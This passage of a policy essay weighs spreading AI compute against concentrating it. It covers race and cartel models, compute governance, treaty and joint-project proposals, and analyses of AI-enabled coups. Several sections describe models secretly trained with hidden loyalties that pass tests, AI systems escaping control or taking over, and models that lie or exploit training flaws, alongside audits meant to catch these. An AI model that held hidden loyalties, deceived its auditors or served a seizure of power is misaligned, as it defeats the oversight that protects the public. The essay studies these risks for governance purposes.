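Other replies treat concentration as a national weakness. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank, told the US government that concentration undermines innovation, security and resilience. If banks, hospitals and schools all use the same cloud, one outage can hit them all. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues that innovation comes from competition, not control. Brennan and colleagues cite the example of Arm, which listed its shares and beat quarterly estimates after Nvidia's takeover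 failed. But one company's results are weak evidence, because nobody knows how Arm would have done under Nvidia.

These replies support separation and equal access better than they support building less. A country with far less compute would struggle to train the largest models, and Vipra and Myers West accept that anyone competing in that market has to build ever larger ones. The Climate and Community Institute would rather see a race towards a liveable world, but a government that expects a rival state to gain a decisive lead from compute is unlikely to agree.

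## The case for keeping large-scale compute in few hands

Fear of a rival's lead also drives the case for leaving large-scale compute in few hands. If every developer expects somebody else to build a dangerous system first, none of them wants to be the one that stops. Supporters of this case needn't admire the companies that own the chips. Their premises are:

1. The most capable AI systems may cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
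2. One developer's caution can't prevent this, because a careless rival could cause it alone.
3. Prevention may therefore require a safety standard that binds every frontier developer, or a halt.
4. Either is easier to agree, verify and enforce while few actors have enough compute to train frontier models.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend the first three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Developers don't write a model's behaviour by hand,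 so they can't simply give it the goals they want. Current models still sometimes lie to users or exploit flaws in their training tasks.

On the second premise, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to follow the argument further. Only the fourth premise concerns compute, and it would matter even under a modest safety standard.

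### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

In compute governance, regulators use chips and data centres to observe or restrict AI development. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), some of them then at OpenAI, argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it has four properties.

Large-scale compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Only around 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A regulator can look for such sites in satellite images and electricity records to learn which companies to question. However, AI chips are hard to tell apart from ordinary servers from outside the building, and a determined government could build underground.

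Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. A regulator can order cloud companies to cut off a developer that breaks the rules. Nobody can cut off access to an algorithm once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, look up their speed and work out how large a model they could train in a given time. Lawmakers can then set a threshold and exempt everyone below it. A 2023 US executive order took this approach by requiring companies to report large clusters and training runs, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

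Finally, the chip supply chain depends on a few firms. Governments with authority over those firms, including TSMC and ASML, could register each chip at the factory, record later sales, refuse exports to countries without safety rules, or cap yearly production. Sastry and colleagues also describe a "compute reserve", an authority that would buy most of the newest chips and release them faster or slower as safety work allowed. They warn that societies rarely trust policymakers with so much power over a whole technical field.

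Dispersal would make chips much harder for inspectors to find, although the supply chain would stay concentrated and they could still count any chips they found. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could be split into 1.25 million clusters of 16. If the chips were H100s, those in each cluster would draw about 11 kilowatts, little enough to hide the cluster in an office building.

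Sastry and colleagues note that spreading compute to more states, whichever they are, could make coordination harder. They also cite the opposite view, that wider access in poorer countries would help coordination by making AI development there more visible.

### A race that rewards carelessness

Even if regulators can find and count the chips, supporters of concentration still have to show that fewer developers would behave more safely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which teams trade safety for speed.

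Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

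The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. Abandoning safety altogether adds 1 to a team's score, which can decide the race if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but usually won't if they range from 0 to 10.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory. However, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when

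s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Risk grows with the number of teams because a team in a crowded field expects to lose, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

The results change when teams know more. If each knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the most risks. If everyone knows everyone's, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a close race is a dangerous one. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

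| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make an AI race more dangerous whenever cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning. They make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to change the number of teams.

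The teams in this model are developers, not owners of chips. If a hundred cloud companies serve two developers, the race has two teams, and a town with a small cluster isn't in it. Spreading out compute adds teams only if it lets more groups train frontier models. Even if it adds none, it could increase the danger by making existing rivals' resources more equal, which would shrink the lead that allows the front-runner to be careful.

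Enmity between teams can matter as much as the number of teams. In the case where no team's capability is known, ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as safe as two with an enmity of 1. Concentrating compute in the hands of two bitter rivals might therefore do little to improve safety.

The model also poses a problem for compute governance. Its races are safer when teams know less about one another, and rivals would learn about one another's resources from a chip registry. Sastry and colleagues expect transparency to calm races in most cases. Their example is the Cold War "missile gap", when the United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers and came under pressure to build more of its own. The model, however, describes teams that respond to one another without any agreement, whereas inspections are valuable mainly because they make agreements possible.

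### How many rivals can keep an agreement

Economists have studied agreements among rivals in the form of cartels. In the textbook model of repeated price competition, n identical firms agree to charge the monopoly price and split the profit, π, equally. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and nobody earns anything more. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the agreement pays if

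(π ÷ n) × 1 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Each additional firm reduces the others' share of the benefit from cooperating, while the gain from cheating stays the same. For AI developers, cheating would mean skipping an agreed safeguard, or training during a halt, to get ahead.

The number of firms that can sustain the agreement also depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose a period lasts three months and δ is 0.9, so that ten firms can just sustain the agreement. If a firm could cheat unnoticed for a year, it would collect four quarters of full profit, and the condition would become 1/n ≥ 1 − δ⁴. At most two firms could then sustain the agreement. Good monitoring can therefore make up for a larger number of parties, which weakens the case for concentration unless the monitoring is good because of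 concentration.

In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran laboratory experiments on how the number of firms in a market affects collusion. Participants played firms that chose how much to produce, with prices falling as total output rose. Firms in such a market collude by producing less in total than they would if each maximized its own profit given what the others produced. The experiments found some collusion in markets with two firms, roughly the output expected without collusion in markets with three, and no collusion in markets with four or five.

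Other researchers then reported that collusion grows if the game lasts long enough, so Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs became more collusive, but no group of four became permanently collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, which reviews later experiments, reports mostly similar effects where participants couldn't communicate or punish one another.

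These results suggest that five hyperscalers are already too many for an unspoken understanding. But companies and governments can talk, sign agreements and admit inspectors, so the experiments are poor evidence about a treaty. The agreements developers have made since 2023 are better evidence about their willingness to cooperate.

AI also differs from these markets in ways that make agreement harder. Firms in a textbook cartel can see each other's prices, but AI developers can't see much of their rivals' work on safety and new algorithms. Developers are also unequal. A firm that received 10% of the benefit would need a δ of at least 0.9, however few partners it had. SpaceXAI had about 10% of the compute used by the five leading developers in Epoch's December 2025 figures. If benefits were proportional to compute, keeping SpaceXAI in an agreement of five would be as hard as keeping any member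 in a group of ten equals.

Outsiders can also undermine a pause, because it gives them time to catch up, just as a cartel's high prices attract new firms. The largest difficulty is that a developer that cheats might use AI to build ever more capable successors and gain a lead that nobody could reverse. Cartel members comply because they expect to be punished later for cheating, but it would be too late to punish a developer with such a lead. An agreement would therefore have to stop cheating before it succeeded.

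An AI disaster would also hurt a developer that broke an agreement to hold back, so a developer that expected a disaster would have a reason to comply even when nobody was watching. That reason is weak for developers who think the danger is small, and they are the ones an agreement most needs to bind.

There is also evidence that large groups can restrain themselves. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, some for centuries. Those that lasted tended to have clear membership rules, monitors accountable to the users, and penalties that grew with the offence. Garrido-Merchán would apply the same principles to shared compute and models.

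Ostrom's findings count against any claim that only a handful of actors can cooperate. But the communities she studied limited who could use the shared resource, and there would be no such limit if anyone could buy a large cluster. Overgrazing also damages a pasture slowly enough for the community to catch and fine the herder. If one training run could cause a catastrophe, penalties that increase with repeated offenses would come too late.

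### A treaty to halt and a project to build

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would use its own means to check on the other. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is well below the current frontier. People could keep using existing models.

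The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner who stayed within the limit and worked alone could therefore do little in secret.

Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through sales records, power use and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues insist on this step because the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, even if they are a small share of the total. If one per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were gathered into one efficient cluster, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and a half. Each further year of sales would make the search harder.

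Controlling chips wouldn't be enough, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, one H100 could do in two and a half years what 16 do now, and eventually consumer computers would become dangerous. They would therefore also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, which they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do. They regret this part of the plan. They would introduce the treaty in stages, and admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

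The treaty would concentrate control of chips more than ownership of them. It would limit where chips are and what they run, so in principle many companies could own the hardware inside the monitored buildings.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, proposes much greater consolidation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He describes a partnership in which the United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies would share the cost of a giant cluster, much as several countries shared the cost of developing the F-35 fighter. If a pilot went well, the partners would build larger clusters and bring in the remaining private and national projects.

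Belfield would do this through the supply of chips, without banning private training runs. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Other developers could join the project, build smaller models or adapt the project's models. Older chips would later go to licensed companies and public bodies. He describes the change as going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". A companion agreement would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their AI rules.

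He ranks the allied project above purely private or national ones on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. He ranks a national project first on security and the allied one last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

Both plans rely on controlling chips, but for nearly opposite ends. Scher and colleagues want China to join an agreement to stop. Belfield would exclude China, for fear of espionage, while his project worked towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across all cognitive tasks. In the race model, that leaves two teams with considerable enmity between them. Belfield expects the allies to have a clear lead, which would let them take their time over safety, and suggests inspections to reassure China. But knowing how the work was going might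 do little to reassure a government that feared the finished system.

### Agreements against the public

Anything that helps a few actors keep a safety agreement also helps them collude against everyone else. Economists developed the cartel model to explain price-fixing. Companies that could verify one another's restraint could also limit supply, agree on terms for customers and describe the result as safety. If there were only one project, customers and researchers it turned away would have no comparable alternative, and a small group within it might use its systems to seize power.

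Belfield accepts that his project would concentrate power further and calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He also expects the allies to act as a check, because they could withdraw. But he thinks the United States would make the final decisions, and an ally that left might lose access to the newest chips. Countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to leave most credibly, because their companies are essential to the supply chain.

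Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous. Without a treaty, they expect a private company, perhaps with government help, to build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. A halt would give societies time to create better institutions, while shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse by the inspectors.

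This is a good answer for a treaty that denies superintelligence to everyone, including its enforcers, but a much weaker one for a project that intends to build advanced AI. Belfield has to rely on a different argument, that rising costs will soon leave only a few giant companies, single governments or an alliance able to compete. If he is right about costs, the public can only choose among concentrated powers, and an alliance of democracies may be the easiest to hold to account. If training became cheap enough for many others to compete, his project would create much of the concentration it was meant to manage.

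Open-source advocates would reject the comparison with a private monopoly, because they also want to prevent one. Like Buterin, Scher and colleagues worry that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are easier to carry out than to defend against. They add that even where defenders would eventually win, as in computer security, attackers could have capable AI before anyone had fixed the vulnerable systems.

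Sastry and colleagues suggest limits on those who control compute. They would exempt small-scale computing, use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, and review the rules periodically. These safeguards would protect ordinary users from an overreaching regulator but would do less about collusion among the companies, which outsiders could detect only if they knew what the companies had agreed to.

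## Proposals to limit concentrated power without scattering hardware

Some researchers fear a seizure of power as much as they fear careless developers. They doubt that scattering hardware is safe, so they look for other ways to stop whoever runs the most capable AI from dominating everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an organisation that researches how societies might handle the arrival of very advanced AI.

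### Coups that need few supporters

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power and failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader could replace those people with systems that obeyed no one else, and could then carry out a coup with hardly anyone's consent.

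Davidson and colleagues think a head of state or a general could seize power openly by having AI systems built to be personally loyal. The head of an AI company might instead secretly train systems that behave normally and pass every test, but act for that person when an opportunity comes. Since AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on. A few executives or officials might also keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could resist.

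The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would make a seizure of power depend on many people again:

- Developers would write a rule against assisting coups into the model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and would publish it.
- Several independent teams would test whether models follow the specification, and auditors with access to training data and code would look for secret loyalties.
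- Developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small circle had them exclusively.
- Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and stop any single person from commanding enough of it to take over.
- Legislatures and courts would build up the expertise to oversee AI projects.

The threat depends on AI's ability to replace a state's workforce, which today's systems lack, and on the systems obeying reliably. Research that makes AI more obedient could therefore make a coup easier, unless the systems also refuse unlawful orders. Unreliable AI offers little protection, because a leader who arms AI systems and dismisses the people who could overrule them gives a misaligned system a chance to take control.

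### One Western project or several

Davidson and colleagues advise against merging developers into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) had examined the kind of merger Belfield proposes (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

A merger would end the race among Western companies. But teams inside one project can race too, and regulators might be able to restrain a race among separate companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and want to look responsible. A merger could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling Western compute might lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would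 find it hard to call a pause.

The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would attract earlier and more determined attacks. Forethought expects a merger to help more against less capable thieves than against China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal the model weights.

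Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced and no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems to others and would work more closely with the government. Its founders could require it to share access and submit to oversight, but Forethought notes that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to abandon.

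Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but stresses that this conclusion could easily be wrong. The conclusion depends partly on Forethought's estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer a merger.

Extra projects could add risk even without a race, though the analysis treats them mainly as a cause of racing. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of building a system that escaped human control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Developers share methods, so their failures would tend to coincide, which would lower that figure. A single project that built five such systems would face much the same odds unless it was more careful, so merging the projects would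 reduce this risk only if it led to fewer or safer attempts.

Belfield argues that rising costs will leave only a few giant projects anyway. Forethought accepts that there will be fewer projects, but not that there must be only one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. By the same reasoning, ten developers would need revenue of ten times the cost, so the argument supports having a few projects better than it supports having many.

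Forethought has since turned to projects shared among countries. Its *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress speeds up enough. Who belongs to the project, and who votes in it, would then matter greatly. A Forethought note tentatively concludes that an international project is feasible and desirable. Forethought researchers discuss Intelsat, the consortium that countries formed in the 1960s to run communications satellites, as one possible model.

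### Development, service and control

People who disagree about AI concentration are often talking about different things. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an online essay, separates concentration of development (few organisations build the leading models), of service (few companies run models for customers) and of control (few people decide what AI systems do). Control here refers to the tasks AI systems carry out, not the chips they run on.

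Suppose one company trains every leading model and publishes the weights, a thousand companies host them, and a billion people choose what to use them for. Development is concentrated, but hosting and control are not. If a government then orders all thousand hosts to work only for its leader, control becomes concentrated, even though the number of developers and hosts hasn't changed.

OpenAI's programme for academic researchers is an existing example of dispersed control with concentrated development and service. Participants use the company's frontier models for free and choose their own research questions, but OpenAI still builds and runs the models and can withdraw the offer.

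A commenter on the essay objected that this makes control depend on the other two, since a company that builds and runs the models can cut everyone else off. The author replied that Amazon owns its cloud servers but lets customers run what they like because it needs their money. Contracts and laws could protect users of AI in the same way.

The reply describes today's cloud market well, but it is weaker for the future that worries Davidson and colleagues, in which a company with a large AI workforce might gain more from using its systems than from renting them out. The need for customers restrains a company much as the need for soldiers restrains a dictator, and AI could remove both needs. If the systems were secretly loyal to someone else, users would also only seem to control them. Spreading control therefore helps most when somebody outside the developer can verify that users have control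 and has the power to defend it.

### Konwinski's research commons

In his July 2026 essay, Konwinski proposes adding a research commons alongside the leading developers, without redistributing their chips. Scientists from universities and industry would share frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models and operational support, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Konwinski objects to private companies deciding who may work at the frontier, and cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed that the decision was its to make.

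Independent researchers would check AI developers by testing their claims, finding faults and publishing alternatives, though they couldn't order a company to stop. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that Konwinski also wants open researchers to own the benchmarks that influence what developers optimise for.

The plan could easily fail for lack of money. Konwinski has put $100 million of his own into the Laude Institute, which funds open AI research. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy about 3,200 chips, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, estimates that leading in open models would take several clusters of more than 10,000 H100-class chips, and warns against splitting the money among many small projects. One such cluster would be less than 1% of the compute Anthropic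 was using at the end of 2025. Staff are expensive too. Heath reports that frontier laboratories and large technology companies now pay over ten times as much as universities, up from two or three times a decade ago.

Konwinski concedes that a commons can't match the largest laboratories' budgets, but argues that scarcity can lead researchers to new architectures, alignment techniques and evaluations that richer laboratories overlook. There is some support for this in evaluation, where a Laude-funded team built a test of AI agents that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited when the company released Claude 4. Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, is also working with the US National Science Foundation to build a shared cluster of Nvidia chips for open research. These examples make a commons more credible as a source of scrutiny than as a rival to the frontier developers. But testing a closed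 model properly requires the developer's permission, so the commons would need a legal right of access or models of its own that were nearly as good.

Independence could also be a problem. Observer's *Perplexity AI and Databricks Co-Founder Andy Konwinski Launches $100M A.I. Institute* (2025) lists Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, among Laude's board members. Companies that help pay for a commons might expect some influence over it. If the commons reached the frontier, its published methods would help careless developers as well as careful ones. Konwinski answers that safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors, but he doesn't say what the commons should refuse to publish.

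### Many institutions with limited authority

In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers starts from existing institutions and rejects proposals by groups such as AI Now to move authority over AI to the communities it affects. He asks who would count as the community and how it would stop an articulate minority from taking over. Small community models would still need compute, common standards and somebody to settle disputes, and he doubts that communities could provide these by voluntary agreement.

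Chalmers prefers a "polycentric" arrangement, in which many bodies each have authority over a limited area and none over everything. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that use AI its members consider unsafe. An insurer could charge doctors more if they ignored professional norms, and a procurement officer could reject systems that fell short. Doctors learn how AI fails in medicine by using it, so he trusts them to govern that use better than a distant regulator would.

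A higher authority would handle problems that no profession can, such as the security of model weights and limits on dangerous capabilities. Chalmers borrows this structure from Ostrom's "nested enterprises". For example, in eastern Spain, associations of farmers share out the water in each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia resolves disputes between them. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw summarises the idea in his own words as "bounded decentralisation with explicit constitutional guardrails".

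Commenters on the Cosmos Institute site saw several ways for these checks to fail. A profession might call an AI system unsafe to protect its members' jobs. An insurer or hospital that can't do without a supplier will comply with that supplier's terms. The developers would still control the compute and weights that everyone else depends on. Chalmers accepts in the essay that checks on use can't undo the concentration of frontier development, but argues that a developer facing many independent institutions has to satisfy all of them, whereas it might capture a single regulator.

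This approach suits AI that companies sell to hospitals, banks and schools, but it does little about systems that a developer uses only for itself, because those need no licence or buyer. Military procurement is an important exception, because an officer who refuses to rely on a single AI supplier makes a coup harder.

*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes an approach that gives users more power. Local stewards, accountable to the communities they serve, would run small AI systems and connect them through open protocols. Anyone could leave a provider and take their accumulated data along, as people keep a phone number when they change carrier. The right to leave limits a provider's power only if users have a comparable alternative, which they may have for most uses. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*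 (Vance-Law and Bligen, 2026), a report for the Decentralization Research Center based on 36 interviews, identifies working alternatives at every layer of the AI stack except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

### Checks inside a few developers

The remaining design accepts that a few organisations will train the most capable models and tries to divide power within and around those organisations. Outside auditors would inspect the models and how developers use them. No executive could change a model's specification or obtain an unrestricted copy without others' agreement. The specification would be public, so anyone who found a model favouring its developer could point to the rule it had broken.

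Forethought also suggests dividing authority between organisations. A single project could be limited to training the underlying models and testing their safety. Several private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. If there were several projects instead, each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system.

A determined insider could get around many of these rules. Auditors may miss a model's well-hidden loyalty, or see only the models the company chooses to show them. A public specification offers no protection if executives privately use a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse. Davidson and colleagues answer that the rules must cover internal use and that several independent teams should look for hidden loyalties, since one team is easier to fool or corrupt. Auditors would need lasting access, perhaps as embedded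 evaluators, which some developers have promised to admit.

Forethought itself raises the harder objection that a project might ignore its checks once it had become very powerful. Part of its answer is to keep the leader from getting too far ahead. A law could require the leading developer to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the developer to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer's compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, a tenfold gap is a lead of just over a year. Rivals would still need enough chips to use the weights they bought, so this check works only if compute isn't too concentrated.

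Somebody must also be able to act on what the auditors find. A government can shut down a data centre if a company's chief executive is trying to seize power, but it might not if its own head is the one doing so. Courts, legislators and officials would then have to refuse to cooperate before AI systems had replaced the people who carry out their orders.

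## Whether compute is what confers power in AI

Arguments for spreading compute and for keeping it in few hands both assume that the organisations with the most chips will have the most powerful AI. If a developer could build equally capable AI with a hundredth of the hardware, spreading chips would do little to balance power, and inspectors who counted chips would overlook dangerous projects.

### Effective compute and the time it takes to catch up

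A model's capability depends on its developer's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation, relative to some starting date. If a new method lets a developer reach the same test score with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

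*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers can train a better model on a given budget. Those with the largest budgets therefore discover new capabilities first, and by the time smaller developers reproduce them, the leaders usually have more capable models.

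Suppose a follower has 1% of the leader's training budget, spends the same amount every year and learns of every new method at once. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing, the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The time it needs to match today's frontier is

t = ln 100 ÷ ln (3 × 1.3) ≈ 3.4 years

If algorithms improved sixfold a year, followers would wait 2.2 years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses yearly improvement factors of 2.8 for algorithms and 1.36 for chips, which again give a wait of about 3.4 years. The algorithm figure dates from early 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it may be too low for recent progress. But the assumption that followers learn every method at once is generous to them. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2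 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

The leader's compute also keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the physical compute used in frontier training runs grows about 4.1-fold a year. If that continued while the follower's spending stayed flat, the leader's advantage in effective compute would rise from 100-fold to almost 5,000-fold over those 3.4 years. The follower would by then have today's best model but be much further behind the new one.

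### Why open models are only months behind

Open-weight models are much closer to the best closed models than this calculation suggests, though most of their leading developers have far less compute than the American frontier companies. Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. On average, the open models were four months behind, up from three months in an earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025.

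Four months is a lenient estimate, because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the estimate to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best systems.

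The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and cautions that a single number doesn't show which capabilities they have matched.

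Even a lag of seven months is short for developers with so little compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. Better algorithms alone would take more than two years to make up that difference if they improved threefold a year, or 16 months if they improved sixfold.

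Part of the explanation is that the followers have more money than the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) covers developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, the same calculation gives a lag of 1.7 years, or 1.1 years at the faster rate, and less if the follower's spending is growing.

Sudden breakthroughs also spread faster than average rates imply. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something works saves followers many failed attempts. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

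Distillation probably helps followers most. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, so it benefits from the leader's compute without paying for it. Epoch tentatively estimates that this can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold. About four billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a word) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax, one of three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distilling its Claude models, may have obtained 100 billion tokens.

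Distillation works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch doubts that distillation and copying together can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it calls the evidence limited.

Distillation also makes the lag a poor guide to how well followers would do without the leader's models. They can learn from a leader's model only while the leader lets people use it. A company that kept its best systems to itself, as in the coups that Davidson and colleagues fear, would cut off this source of progress when others most needed to keep up.

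Still, followers can already do much valuable work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for anything economically valuable, but that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

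### Do small budgets catch up in the end?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. It compares a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on each training run, with a leader that starts from the same budget but increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

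Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. They use a formula fitted to earlier models, where C is effective compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 ÷ C^0.155

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, since some of what people write is unpredictable. Each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. At the assumed growth rates, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer for less than half its peak advantage.

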